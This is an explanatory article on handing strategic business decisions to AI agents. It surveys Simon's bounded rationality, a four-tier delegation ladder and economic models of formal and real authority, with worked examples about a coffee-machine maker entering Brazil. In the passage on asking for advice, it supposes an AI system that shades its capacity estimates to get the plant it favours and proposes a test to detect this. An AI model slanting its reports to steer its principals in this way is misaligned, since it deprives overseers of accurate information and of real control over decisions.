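# Delegating strategic decisions to AI agents within organisations

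## What strategic decisions are and how classic theory explains them

Delegating strategic decisions to AI agents means giving software some or all of the authority over choices that set an organisation's direction, such as what to sell, how to price it, where to invest and whom to hire. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools such as email, payments or other software. Most current agents are built on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text to interpret and produce language. Companies have long used computers for routine decisions but left strategic ones to people. As that changes, organisations have to work out how good the agents' decisions are, how to oversee them and who is accountable for them.

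A strategic decision is a commitment of resources that shapes an organisation's long-term performance and is hard to reverse. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) emphasises long-term courses of action that can determine how a firm performs, while *Handbook of Decision Making* (Nutt and Wilson, 2010) emphasises size, expense and precedent. Expense alone does not make a decision strategic. An airline spends heavily on fuel, for example, but buying next week's supply is routine.

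### One decision: entering a new market

Suppose a German maker of coffee machines is considering selling in Brazil. The firm does not know how many machines Brazilians will buy at each price, and it has no past sales there from which to estimate. Its choices also depend on one another. A low price requires local assembly, local assembly is profitable only at high volume, and high volume requires a low price. Firms already in the market will respond with discounts or exclusive deals with shops, and the strength of their response will depend on how boldly the German firm enters.

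Once the firm has built a plant and signed up distributors, getting out means selling the plant at a loss and paying off staff and dealers. The results are slow to arrive and hard to interpret. If sales disappoint after three years, the cause may be a bad decision, a fall in the currency or a poor local manager, and the firm can't observe what would have happened if it had stayed at home. It makes a choice like this perhaps once a decade, so it gets little practice. Csaszar and colleagues add that the problem can be too complex for managers to work through in their heads.

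### Bounded rationality and satisficing

The classic theory starts with that last difficulty. Herbert Simon (1916–2001), an American political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics and helped found AI research, met it in a field study in Milwaukee in 1934–35. The school board and the city's public works department jointly managed the playgrounds. Simon (1978) recalled in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* that the heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on the programme's purpose and did not seem to be fighting over territory, yet they constantly quarrelled about how to split the money between maintaining the grounds and supervising play.

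In Simon's example, two men had to divide a playground budget. According to economics textbooks, they should have shifted money between uses until the last dollar did equal good in each. They couldn't do this because nobody could measure what a dollar of supervision produced, and because they had incompatible ideas of a playground. One saw it as a patch of green in a grey city, the other as a place where children played with adult guidance. Simon concluded that when a broad goal gives no usable guidance, people judge by a narrower goal that they can connect to action. Which one they pick depends on their experience, their department and sometimes their ambition.

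The textbook model assumes that the decision maker knows every alternative, knows or can compute the consequences of each, is certain how much she values those consequences now and will value them later, and can compare all of them on one consistent scale. The coffee-machine maker meets none of these conditions. Bounded rationality is Simon's account of choice by people with limited knowledge, attention and computing power, who reason as well as those limits allow.

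Simon's best-known mechanism is satisficing, which means searching only until an option is good enough. If $V(x)$ is the value of an option $x$, an optimiser surveys all the options and picks the one with the highest $V(x)$. A satisficer has an aspiration level $A$, looks at options $x_1, x_2, x_3, \dots$ in the order they turn up, and takes the first one for which $V(x_n) \geq A$. The aspiration level changes with experience, rising when good options are plentiful and falling when they are scarce.

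An economist can object that a clever optimiser would also stop searching at some point, since search costs money. That is true, and Simon had shown it himself with the sale of a house. Suppose offers fall evenly between £300,000 and £400,000, and waiting for each further offer costs £2,000. The seller should hold out for a price $r$ at which the expected gain from one more offer just equals the cost of waiting for it. In thousands of pounds,

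$$\frac{(400-r)^2}{200} = 2,$$

which gives $r = 380$, so she should take the first offer of £380,000 or more. But she can work this out only if she knows the spread of offers and the cost of waiting. A seller who knows neither can still start from what the neighbours got and come down after a few weak offers. Simon granted that in the long run the adjusting aspiration level might even arrive at the optimiser's answer. His point was that people can actually follow the satisficing rule with the information they have.

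Milton Friedman had defended the textbook model by arguing that unrealistic assumptions do no harm if the model's predictions about markets are right. Simon replied that most of the market facts cited in its favour fit both that model and his own theory. For example, Gary Becker, who was sympathetic to the textbook model, had pointed out that demand falls when prices rise whether buyers maximise or follow some cruder rule. Researchers can also go into firms and watch people make decisions. Such observation matters more for delegation than for predicting markets, because anyone who wants to hand over part of a decision has to know how the decision is actually made.

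### Premises, authority and acceptance

Simon's *Administrative Behavior* (1947) argues that large organisations cope with these individual limits by supplying the premises from which people choose, and that they rarely dictate the choice itself. The premises are the goals people should pursue, the facts they should take as given and the options they should compare. For example, head office might set the Brazil team a required return of 12 per cent, give it an exchange-rate forecast and ask for three options by March. Those premises settle much of the team's conclusion in advance. Dividing the work among specialists also helps, because each specialist then faces a problem small enough to think about.

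The drawback of specialisation is that people see what their job has taught them to see. Simon and DeWitt Dearborn gave executives a written business case and asked them to identify the company's main problem. Sales and accounting executives mostly found a sales problem, while manufacturing executives found a problem of internal organisation. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019) argues that Simon's book was still surprisingly confident about how well organisations gather information and decide, and cites failures at Boeing, Purdue Pharma and the US Federal Emergency Management Agency as evidence against that view. The criticism is fair, because premises passed down a hierarchy can be wrong, and people who receive them ready-made have little reason to check them.

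Chester Barnard, a telephone executive whose book *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) shaped Simon's thinking, argued that an order carries authority only if the person who receives it accepts it. To accept it, she has to understand it, believe that it fits the organisation's purpose, find it compatible with her own interests and be able to carry it out. Within a certain range she complies without considering these conditions, but orders outside that range fail. Barnard called this range the zone of indifference, and Simon called it the zone of acceptance.

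Simon used the same idea to explain why firms hire employees when they could buy each service by contract. An employer who hires a secretary does not yet know which letters will need typing, and the secretary does not much mind which letters they are. Simon argued that this uncertainty and relative indifference make it worthwhile for both to agree on a wage and a range of tasks now and leave the particular task for later. The case for giving anyone discretion rests on the same uncertainty, because an employer who could foresee every situation could write the instructions down.

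### Coalitions, interruptions and politics

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March, Simon's colleagues at Carnegie in Pittsburgh, argued that a firm is a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers who want different things. This dropped the earlier assumption that an organisation has a common set of goals, even if its members understand them imperfectly. The members of the coalition seldom settle their conflicts. Instead, the sales department gets a sales target, the factory gets a steady production plan and finance gets a profit figure. Each target only has to be acceptable, and the firm attends to whichever one is in trouble at the moment. Contradictory goals can coexist for years because nobody considers them all at once.

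Firms search for new options in a similar way. They start when a result falls below its aspiration level, and they look first near the symptom of the problem and near what they already do. The coffee-machine maker with falling sales will first blame the sales force, then try a discount, then a new advertising agency. It will consider Brazil only after these remedies have failed, by which time it may be late. This is bounded rationality at the level of the firm, and it predicts that organisations will overlook good options far from current practice even when information about them is easy to get.

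*The Structure of "Unstructured" Decision Processes* (Mintzberg, Raisinghani and Théoret, 1976) analyses 25 strategic decisions and divides the process into three phases. In identification, someone notices a problem or an opportunity and works out what kind it is. In development, people search for a ready-made solution or design one. This phase takes most of the effort. In selection, they screen the options, evaluate those that remain and obtain approval.

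Real decisions don't follow this tidy order, though. Events known as interrupts, such as a blocked permit, a new rival or a director's objection, send them back to an earlier phase. A large decision consists of many small ones, which is why management textbooks call this account the *incremental decision process model*, and the final choice may be quite unlike what anyone had in mind at the start. A delegate that takes over the decision to enter Brazil therefore takes over a series of steps spread over months, and it may well have settled the outcome by the time the board votes.

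Strategic decisions depend a good deal on who holds power. Kathleen Eisenhardt and Mark Zbaracki, reviewing the research in 1992, concluded that strategic decision makers are boundedly rational and that the powerful tend to win the battles over choice. They build alliances, time their proposals and control who receives which information. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, applies this to AI, arguing that one has to ask whose objectives define an AI-assisted evaluation and who can challenge its premises. A director who writes the instructions for the firm's AI system gains power that others have reason to compete for.

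### Simon's forecast of 1960

Simon did not expect people to go on making all these decisions. In *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), he divided decisions into two kinds. Programmed decisions have enough structure for a routine to handle them, such as reordering stock when it runs low. Nonprogrammed decisions are novel and have no ready procedure. O'Reilly's *How Do Nonprogrammed Decisions Differ from Programmed Decisions?* gives the examples of buying another company and working out which global markets offer the most potential, so the Brazilian question is a typical nonprogrammed decision.

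Simon expected machines to become capable of both programmed and nonprogrammed decisions. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, quotes his forecast that in much less than twenty-five years it would be technically possible to replace people with machines in every function of an organisation. People would then do the work in which they had a comparative advantage. If computers were a hundred times faster than executives at investment decisions but only ten times faster at handling employees' grievances, at equal quality, computers should make the investments and executives should handle the grievances. Muehlhauser (2016) found the same reasoning around a similar, much-mocked forecast by Simon that machines would do "any work that a man can do". Simon expected people to keep rough manual work, face-to-face services and some nonprogrammed problem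 solving, because their disadvantage would be smallest there.

By 1985 the automation of programmed decisions was well under way. Simon had helped to develop one of the tools, a rule for smoothing a factory's production when demand fluctuates. The full problem was too hard to compute, but if every cost is assumed to be quadratic, the best rule is a linear formula that needs only the expected level of sales. This formula is optimal for the simplified factory and may be good enough for the real one. Formal stock-control procedures of this general kind appear to have cut American firms' inventories. Automation went much further in finance, where algorithms accounted for over 78 per cent of trading decisions, according to a 2020 figure from the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Csaszar and colleagues cite.

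Managers kept making the nonprogrammed decisions. *The Structure of “Unstructured” Decision Processes* opens with the complaint that management science had strongly influenced routine work at lower levels but had almost no influence at the top, where organisations most needed better methods. Mintzberg came to doubt the theory as well as the timetable, and dates his disagreement with Simon's view of intuition to *Review of the "New Science of Management Decision"* (1977). Another, simpler obstacle was that, until LLMs arrived, computers could do little with the news, market reports and conversations strategists work from, or with the plans, memos and speeches they produce.

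### What AI relaxes and what it leaves

Two of Simon's four demands on the textbook decision maker, knowing the alternatives and computing their consequences, depend largely on memory and calculation, and AI makes both easier to meet. A system can read every trade report on Brazil, generate hundreds of entry plans and simulate each under many exchange rates. In *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), Felipe Csaszar, a strategy scholar at the University of Michigan, describes "unbounding rationality" through richer models of the problem, wider search, and the pooling of many simulated points of view without the social friction of a committee. Cyert and March's firm, which looks for solutions only near the symptom, would gain much from the wider search.

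Delegating decisions to software can make them more consistent, but how much depends on the software. A conventional scoring program applies the same weights to the four-hundredth proposal as to the first, which a tired committee does not do. LLMs are less dependable. In the same collection, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman cites research up to early 2026 in which the models' reliability had not kept pace with their abilities, and they could be surprisingly poor at noticing missing information. This weakness matters for strategic decisions such as entering a market, which can fail because of a missing fact.

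Simon's remaining demands concern values. Decision-makers must be certain what they want and have one scale on which to compare everything, and more computing power does not meet either demand. Suppose the sales director wants growth, the finance director wants cash, and the founding family wants to keep the jobs in Germany. A program can trade these off once somebody has set the weights. It can also propose weights, or find a plan that all three dislike less. But whose weights to use depends on who has the right to decide, so a supercomputer would not have settled the Milwaukee officials' quarrel. Hill lists setting objectives and evaluating evidence among the constraints that AI may leave unresolved, and infers that cheaper analysis makes it more important to decide what deserves attention. Hill's argument is theoretical and not tested with data, but it follows quite directly from Simon.

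### The delegation ladder

*Can AI Do Strategy?*, an essay by Csaszar and three colleagues that opens the March 2026 special issue of *Strategy Science*, uses a four-tier delegation ladder to describe how much discretion organisations will give to AI. The idea comes from the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars, but the ladder tracks only how much discretion the AI has, not how cleverly it reasons.

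| Tier | Human counterpart | What it could mean for the coffee-machine maker | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Informational support | Analyst | The AI summarises Brazilian import rules and rivals' prices | Light; people keep every decision |
| 2. Recommender | Associate | The AI drafts several entry plans and argues against each | Moderate; people decide and answer for the choice |
| 3. Bounded operator | Unit manager | The AI resets prices in Brazil every week within fixed limits | Formal audits and rules for escalating to a person |
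| 4. Strategic executive | Chief executive | The AI proposes or makes the commitment to enter Brazil | Intensive; liability and board control become the binding constraints |

Four conditions govern how far up the ladder a given decision can go:

- **Verifiability:** someone can score the quality of the decisions credibly, quickly and repeatedly.
- **Bounded downside:** budgets, guardrails or a way back can contain an error.
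- **Specifiable objectives:** the organisation can state what "good" means in a form that does not invite gaming. The trap is Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.
- **Assignable accountability:** the organisation can audit the system and name who is responsible for what it does.

Weekly pricing can meet these conditions reasonably well. Sales figures arrive within days, a price band caps the loss, margin is a usable objective, and a named manager can own the system. Entering Brazil does badly on nearly all of them, for the same reasons that it is a hard decision. Feedback is too slow and noisy to verify the decision, and a half-built factory can't be undone. The essay's central prediction is that AI will enter strategy where performance is easiest to measure, regardless of how deep the reasoning must be. Algorithmic trading is the model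 case. Once a trusted score showed that the machines did better, competition led firms to give them decision rights fairly quickly.

The prediction is plausible, though the essay is a conceptual argument and doesn't test it. An uncomfortable implication is that a firm keen to delegate can make a decision look verifiable by choosing an easy measure, such as first-year sales in Brazil. The firm then gets the same kind of answer as Simon's production formula gives, an optimum for a simplified world.

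Tier 1, the lowest rung of the ladder, deserves more suspicion than the essay gives it. It gets light oversight because people still make every decision. But if Simon was right that organisations steer choices by supplying premises, an AI system that selects the facts and shortens the list of options is already steering those decisions. *Is Strategic Decision-Making Still Human?* (2026), a review of 62 works, describes firms in which algorithms filter options, rank priorities and strongly shape final decisions. Even at Tier 1, people can therefore have the right to decide (formal authority) without effective control over what is decided (real authority).

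### Felin and Csaszar on whether AI can do strategy

In addition to the delegation ladder, the essay sets out a ladder of causal reasoning adapted from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. At level 1, a strategist predicts what will happen if present trends continue. At level 2, the strategist works out what a familiar action will cause. For example, the food-delivery company DoorDash might see that customers with coupons buy more, but it would still need to find out which of them would have bought anyway. At level 3, the strategist applies a known mechanism in a new area, as Apple did when it reasoned from its success with its own phone chips that it could also succeed with its own laptop chips. At level 4, the strategist builds a new model of how value could arise, as Sam Walton did with Walmart. The essay keeps the two ladders separate because it is unclear whether AI will need human-like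 causal reasoning to perform well.

In his contribution to Chatterji and colleagues, Teppo Felin of the University of Utah argues that a valuable strategy begins with a belief about the future that most people think is wrong, whereas an AI system learns from records of the past and reproduces their most common patterns. An LLM trained on everything written up to 1633, if asked about Galileo, would report that the idea of the earth going round the sun was a delusion. Felin cites as evidence Ranke-4B, a language model that University of Zurich researchers trained in 2025 only on texts from before a cutoff date, which he says restates the dominant beliefs of its period. He also cites a 2025 study by Bonelli, which found that venture capitalists who adopted machine learning and predictive analytics got better at picking the kinds of company that had succeeded before, but became less likely to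 back the unusual ventures that turned into rare, huge successes.

Csaszar replies that people, too, can learn only from the past, and that a machine need not think like a strategist to perform like one, just as an aeroplane need not flap its wings to fly. Chess and Go programs, for example, combine rough evaluations of positions with an enormous search. As early evidence that this applies to strategy, he cites the accelerator study he and colleagues published in 2024. In it, experienced investors on average rated business plans from GPT-4-generation language models above those from entrepreneurs. Karim Lakhani of Harvard adds that the right comparison is with actual executives, who rarely reason rigorously about causes either. This somewhat weakens the Galileo example, since most learned advisers in 1633 would have given the same answer as the imaginary LLM.

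The evidence on each side is weaker than the essays' confidence suggests. Ranke-4B, as its name indicates, has about four billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so its limits reveal little about larger systems with tools and time to search. The accelerator study measured what investors liked on paper, and if Felin is right, investors' approval is a poor guide to the ventures that matter most. Bonelli's result is the most informative of the three because real money was at stake, but it concerns older predictive tools used by human investors.

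Go counts against the strong form of Felin's claim, because it shows that a system can move beyond the human record when something scores its attempts. The coffee-machine maker has no such score. Csaszar acknowledges this by making his "yes" conditional on making strategy verifiable. He proposes doing so with benchmarks, such as tests of whether a system can forecast how share prices react to strategic announcements. But a share price on the day of an announcement reflects what investors believe at the time. A system trained to predict it would learn the consensus, and Felin's objection would apply again.

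## A model of delegation, and what a machine delegate changes

When nobody can quickly tell how good a decision is, an organisation that delegates it has to rely on the delegate, the person or machine that makes the decision. Economists have studied this reliance for decades, almost always with human delegates. Their theory sets out the reasons why a principal, the person or body on whose behalf the delegate decides, would delegate at all. Some of those reasons no longer apply when the delegate is an AI system.

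Principals delegate mainly because the delegate knows more or because they are overloaded. The coffee-machine maker's manager in São Paulo has met the distributors, while the chief executive in Germany hasn't and has a dozen other countries to think about. Delegating to him carries two risks for her. His goals may differ from hers, and she can't see everything he does, which economists call hidden action. If sales disappoint, she can't easily tell whether he was unlucky or spent the year courting a distributor who might hire him next.

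*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) gives the standard account of what these risks cost. The principal pays for monitoring, which is defined to include budget limits, pay schemes and operating rules as well as watching the delegate. The delegate may pay for bonding, meaning guarantees that he will not harm the principal or will compensate her if he does. Some gap between his decisions and her interests nearly always remains, and the cost of that gap is called the residual loss. The sum of the three is the agency cost. The paper focuses on shareholders and top managers, but it finds the same problem at every level of firms and in universities and unions.

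### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) models the gap between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have rights over a board, but the board may defer to its executives, who often approve whatever the divisions propose. The explanation, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, is that a superior can always reverse a subordinate's decision but will hold back if the subordinate knows much more than she does and their aims are not too far apart.

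In the model, a principal (she) and a delegate (he) face at least three projects that look identical at the outset. Some are so bad that neither party would choose one without knowing more, and doing nothing is worth zero to both. If the principal makes an effort, she learns what every project is worth with probability $E$, and otherwise learns nothing. The delegate learns the same with probability $e$. Effort lowers their utility by $g_P(E)$ and $g_A(e)$, and each equal increase in the probability of learning lowers it by more than the last.

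The principal's favourite project gives her $B$ and the agent $\beta b$. The agent's favourite gives him $b$ and the principal $\alpha B$. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ lie between 0 and 1, and they measure how well each party does when the other's favourite is chosen. The agent's benefit $b$ is private and comes from perks, new skills or a better career. His wage is fixed. Nobody can describe the projects in advance, so the contract can settle only who will have the right to choose.

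If the principal keeps formal authority, the two expect

$$u_P = EB + (1-E)e\alpha B - g_P(E),$$
$$u_A = E\beta b + (1-E)eb - g_A(e).$$

With probability $E$ she is informed and picks her own favourite. With probability $(1-E)e$ only he is informed. He then proposes his favourite and she approves it, because $\alpha B$ is better than nothing. In that case he has real authority without formal authority.

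If she gives him formal authority, the order reverses, and her information matters only when he has none:

$$u_P^d = e\alpha B + (1-e)EB - g_P(E),$$
$$u_A^d = eb + (1-e)E\beta b - g_A(e).$$

Each party makes an effort up to the point where a little more would cost as much as it brings in. When the principal has authority, these first-order conditions are

$$(1-\alpha e)B = g_P'(E), \qquad (1-E)b = g_A'(e),$$

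and when the delegate has it they are

$$(1-e)B = g_P'(E), \qquad (1-\beta E)b = g_A'(e).$$

The two conditions for the delegate show that he investigates harder when he has the right to decide, an effect Aghion and Tirole call initiative. Under her authority he earns only $(1-E)b$ on his effort, because whenever she is informed she overrules him and his work is wasted. Under his own authority he earns $(1-\beta E)b$, which is more. But she loses control, since he now gets his way even when she knows better.

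### A worked example

Let $B = b = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, and let the efforts cost $E^2$ and $e^2$. If the principal keeps authority, the conditions become $1-\alpha e = 2E$ and $1-E = 2e$. Solving them gives $E = (2-\alpha)/(4-\alpha)$ and $e = 1/(4-\alpha)$, and her payoff is $4/(4-\alpha)^2$. If she gives authority away, the conditions become $1-e = 2E$ and $1-0.5E = 2e$, so $E = 2/7$, $e = 3/7$ and her payoff is $3\alpha/7 + 4/49$.

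| | Principal's effort $E$ | Delegate's effort $e$ | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha=0.5$, she keeps authority | 0.429 | 0.286 | 0.327 |
| $\alpha=0.5$, she gives it away | 0.286 | 0.429 | 0.296 |
| $\alpha=0.8$, she keeps authority | 0.375 | 0.313 | 0.391 |
| $\alpha=0.8$, she gives it away | 0.286 | 0.429 | 0.424 |

At $\alpha=0.5$, the principal and the agent swap effort levels when she gives him the right to decide. At least one of them is informed 59 per cent of the time either way, but his choice now prevails when both are, so delegation leaves her worse off. At $\alpha=0.8$ she minds his choices much less, and his extra effort is worth more to her than the control she gives up. Delegation starts to benefit her at about $\alpha=0.63$.

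Delegation can also be a form of pay. A delegate who values a decision highly will accept a lower wage to make it, so a principal should delegate the decisions that matter a lot to the delegate and little to the principal. Aghion and Tirole think real firms fit this pattern. Head offices have traditionally kept control of long-term investment, advertising and union bargaining, where a division manager's preferred choice can hurt the rest of the firm. They let divisions handle manufacturing and purchasing. By this reasoning, most strategic decisions are poor candidates for delegation, even to people.

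A subordinate can gain real authority while his superior keeps formal authority, if she has too many people to supervise or the decision is urgent. The sooner a product will become obsolete, the less time she spends investigating before she approves his proposal. The best-run firm in the model is always somewhat overloaded, because a superior with no time to interfere can credibly promise not to. Aghion and Tirole note that she would do even better by promising to spend the time on leisure, if her subordinates believed her.

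### A delegate that needs no motivating

Now suppose the chief executive replaces the manager with an AI system. This illustration rests on strong assumptions and is not a result from the 1997 paper. The AI always knows what every project pays, so $e=1$, and its investigations cost nothing. It works just as thoroughly however often she overrules it. Its preferred project is worth 0.8 to her because its training or instructions capture her aims imperfectly. She knows this figure, can still investigate for herself at a cost of $E^2$, and can overrule the AI at no cost.

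If she hands over the right to decide, she gets 0.8 and has no reason to investigate anything. If she keeps it, she gets

$$u_P = E + 0.8(1-E) - E^2.$$

At the margin, effort adds 0.2 per unit to her payoff and subtracts $2E$, so she chooses $E=0.1$ and gets $0.1 + 0.72 - 0.01 = 0.81$. Keeping formal authority is better than delegating by only 0.01, and the AI still settles 90 per cent of the decisions. For any $\alpha$, she investigates a share $(1-\alpha)/2$ of the decisions and gains $(1-\alpha)^2/4$ by keeping authority. At $\alpha = 0.95$, she investigates one decision in forty.

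This holds even if the AI is not omniscient. If it is informed with some fixed probability $k$, the principal gets $\alpha k + (1-\alpha k)^2/4$ by keeping the right and $\alpha k + (1-k)^2/4$ by giving it up, and the first is larger whenever $\alpha$ is below 1. Giving up the right to a human delegate increases the delegate's effort and may lower the wage. Neither reason applies to this machine, because its effort doesn't depend on having authority and it isn't paid. The remaining reason to give it formal authority is to save time. If waiting for the principal's approval costs the firm more than 0.01 per decision, she should let the AI act alone. Waiting could easily cost that much when setting weekly prices, but a decision about a plant in Brazil can wait a week for her signature.

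A middle course, which Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, lets the delegate act without prior approval but allows the principal to stop the project later at a cost. Because stopping is costly, she intervenes only when the damage is large. This arrangement suits decisions that are easy to reverse, such as a price change, but not the construction of a factory.

The 90 per cent figure is a problem for anyone who relies on human approval as a safeguard. The principal in the example approves or rejects every decision and checks as much as is worth her effort, so the figure isn't due to laziness or automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) argues that approval is substantive only when the approver can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks and override the recommendation.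 Otherwise approval may become a formality that leaves her to blame for outcomes she could not control. In 1997 Aghion and Tirole noted growing support among legal specialists for making liability follow real authority, so that directors who oversee fewer activities would bear more liability. Applied to AI, that rule would reward an executive for supervising more systems than she can follow, because her liability would fall.

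The shakiest assumption is that the principal knows $\alpha$. Suppose she believes it is 0.8 but it is really 0.5. She keeps checking one decision in ten and gets 0.54 instead of the 0.81 she expects. She may learn of her mistake only from the decisions she investigates, and if she faces one decision like Brazil a year, she gets about one informative case in a decade. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes adjusting an AI's authority continuously by Bayesian updating as evidence arrives. That could work for pricing, but rare decisions supply too little evidence. A sensible principal would check far more at the beginning than any single decision justifies, because she also learns from each check how much to trust the next recommendation.

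The number of AI agents a person supervises also matters. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) raises the question of how many one person can supervise before tiredness and mistakes make the supervision unreliable. Human managers at least take more initiative when their boss is overloaded, but overload has no such benefit if the AI's effort is fixed.

### Asking for advice instead

The principal can also keep the decision and ask for the delegate's opinion. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares this with delegation when the delegate already knows more than the principal and she can't verify what he reports. *Economics of Procurement and Organizational Design* (Bouvard, Jullien and Martimort, 2025) explains that much of the delegate's knowledge gets lost when she asks for his opinion, because she expects slanted advice and corrects for it, and he expects the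 correction and distorts his report.

Suppose, for illustration, that the best capacity for the Brazilian plant is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100,000 machines a year. Only the local manager knows the answer, and he always wants 10,000 more than is best for the firm. If he decides, the plant is 10,000 too big. If he reports an exact figure, the board can't rely on it, because he will add 10,000 to offset whatever he expects the board to subtract. At best he can credibly report "below 30,000" or "above 30,000", and the board then builds for 15,000 or 65,000. He has no reason to lie, because when the best capacity is exactly 30,000 he wants 40,000, which is equally far from the two plants the board might build. The board's typical error (the root mean square) is then about 17,600, so it would do better to let him decide. The board should ignore him and build for 50,000 only if his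 bias exceeded about 29,000.

Dessein's general result is that the principal should delegate as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually makes her worse off unless the conflict is extreme, because a delegate who expects a veto starts distorting again. Keeping the right always helped in the AI example above because the system did not tailor its reports to the board's reaction. If an AI system overestimates the best capacity by 10,000 whatever the board does with the figure, the board can subtract 10,000 and be exactly right, so it does better to take advice than to delegate. If the system shades its estimates to get the plant it favours, Dessein's result applies. A firm could test for this by telling the system that the board will discount its figures and seeing whether they rise.

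The case for delegation is limited even when the delegate is a person. In Deimen and Szalay's (2016) model, the expert chooses what to learn. An expert who must persuade the decision-maker studies her interests as well as his own, while one who decides alone studies only what serves him, so she prefers taking his advice to delegating. Bouvard and colleagues add that a principal who could gather and process all the information for free, and write complete contracts, would do at least as well by centralising. AI at head office moves firms some way towards those conditions. If it can read every sales report from São Paulo, the chief executive needs a local manager's judgement less, and AI may concentrate strategic decisions at the top.

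### What a better AI does to human effort

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, studied an AI that works for the principal in this way. In their version of the 1997 model, an AI replaces the principal's own investigation. It learns the payoffs with probability $E$ at no cost and picks her favourite project. She still has a human delegate, and gives the final say either to him or to the AI.

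The human's return on effort is $(1-E)b$ if the AI has the final say and $(1-\beta E)b$ if he does. Both fall as $E$ rises, because the more often the AI finds an answer, the less often his work changes anything. He therefore works less. Athey and colleagues compare him to a driver who falls asleep at the wheel of a partly self-driving car.

A more capable AI can therefore leave the firm worse off. With $B=b=1$, $\alpha=0.8$ and the paper's illustrative effort cost, $e^2/2$, a human working without AI investigates fully and the firm gets 0.8. If an AI finds the answer half the time and has the final say, the human halves his effort because he expects his own answer to count only half the time. The firm then gets $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.70$. An AI with the final say leaves the firm better off than the human alone only if it succeeds more than 75 per cent of the time. Leaving the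 final say with the human helps a little, giving 0.725 if $\beta=0.5$. Hiding the AI's answer until he has reported would not help, because he chooses his effort before seeing it.

Athey and colleagues conclude that a principal might deliberately use a less reliable AI, or even one biased towards choices the manager dislikes, so that the manager works harder to keep it from deciding. A board seems unlikely to approve such a purchase. The basic model leaves out simpler remedies, such as paying the manager for results. Athey drew a milder lesson for Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020), that organisations need to change how they motivate people when AI does part of their jobs. The problem also shrinks as the AI approaches perfection, because a firm with $E=1$ gets the full payoff however little effort people make. In this example the firm does worst when the AI finds the answer about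 40 per cent of the time, whoever has the final say.

All this assumes that the human and the AI are looking for the same answer, so if one finds it, the other's work is redundant. Orzach and Quist (2024), in *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration*, modelled a boss and an employee whose efforts complement each other. The employee generates ideas, and the boss finds out which of them would fail. In their example, Steve Jobs asked for 50 versions of a cardboard box before approving one. Apple's designers often said that his interventions motivated them. If the boss and employee have similar aims and the extra information is valuable, more intervention makes the employee work harder, because an undetected bad idea would hurt him too.

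Their model suggests that the division of labour matters a good deal, although it contains no AI. A system that writes its own entry plan for Brazil competes with the manager who is writing one, while a system that searches his plan for fatal mistakes may make his work more worthwhile. All of these results are theoretical, and experiments are needed to find out how people behave when they work with an AI.

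### Whether managers would follow an AI strategist

Choosing a strategy achieves little if the rest of the organisation ignores it. *AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025) starts from the economist Eric Van den Steen's definition of strategy as "the smallest set of choices to optimally guide other choices". For example, once the coffee-machine maker decides to make cheap machines for Brazil, the factory, the designers and the sales team can each work out many of their own choices.

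In the model a strategist, human or AI, investigates a decision and forms a view that is right with probability $\nu_S$. A strategist with control simply imposes that view. One with only influence announces it, and the manager responsible follows with probability $\rho$. Otherwise he uses his own judgement, which is right with probability $\nu_M$. Influence therefore produces the right decision with probability

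$$\rho\nu_S + (1-\rho)\nu_M.$$

Gans makes up numbers for two decisions at a manufacturer. Left alone, the managers would be right 80 per cent of the time about the supply chain and 60 per cent of the time about entering a new market. The formula then gives these results.

| Decision | Strategist | Chance that managers follow | Right with influence only | Right with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
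| Supply chain | AI | 85% | 88.5% | 90% |
| Supply chain | Human | 70% | 76.5% | 75% |
| New market | AI | 40% | 64% | 70% |
| New market | Human | 80% | 76% | 80% |

Giving the AI control adds only 1.5 percentage points to its result in the supply chain, where managers can see the evidence and mostly follow it, but 6 points in the new market, where they don't. Gans infers that an AI needs formal authority least where its analysis is strongest. He also counts a benefit from making decisions fit together, which the table leaves out but which supports the same conclusion.

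Control would help the AI most in the new market, Brazil, but the human strategist does better there with or without control. Gans therefore recommends human strategists with AI advice for decisions like this one. Gans recommends formal AI control, under human oversight, only for intermediate cases such as choosing a production technology, where data exist but people disagree about what they mean.

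Gans calls the paper a thought experiment and concedes that he extrapolates from stereotypes when he contrasts analytical machines with intuitive people. His opening example is Data, the android in *Star Trek*, who takes command of a starship and alarms a subordinate by not explaining his reasoning. Language models, by contrast, can produce a fluent rationale for nearly any recommendation. Gans also points out that an AI could explain a strategy to every manager at once, which no chief executive can do.

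If fluency makes managers more willing to follow an AI's advice without making the advice more accurate, the AI's greater influence can do harm. Suppose managers deciding on the new market would be right 60 per cent of the time on their own, while the AI is right only 50 per cent of the time. If they follow the AI 90 per cent of the time, they will be right 51 per cent of the time. Barnard treated acceptance as the source of authority, but managers' acceptance of a strategist's advice is weak evidence that the strategist deserves authority.

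### Where the comparison with an employee fails

The most obvious difference between a human delegate and a machine is pay. When Aghion and Tirole extend their model to a delegate who responds to money, a large enough bonus makes him always recommend the principal's preferred project. A smaller bonus still makes him investigate more and the principal check less, which increases his real authority. They cite General Electric in the 1980s, where head office ran the mature businesses through budgets and bonuses but was closely involved in aircraft engines and medical equipment, whose results were harder to measure.

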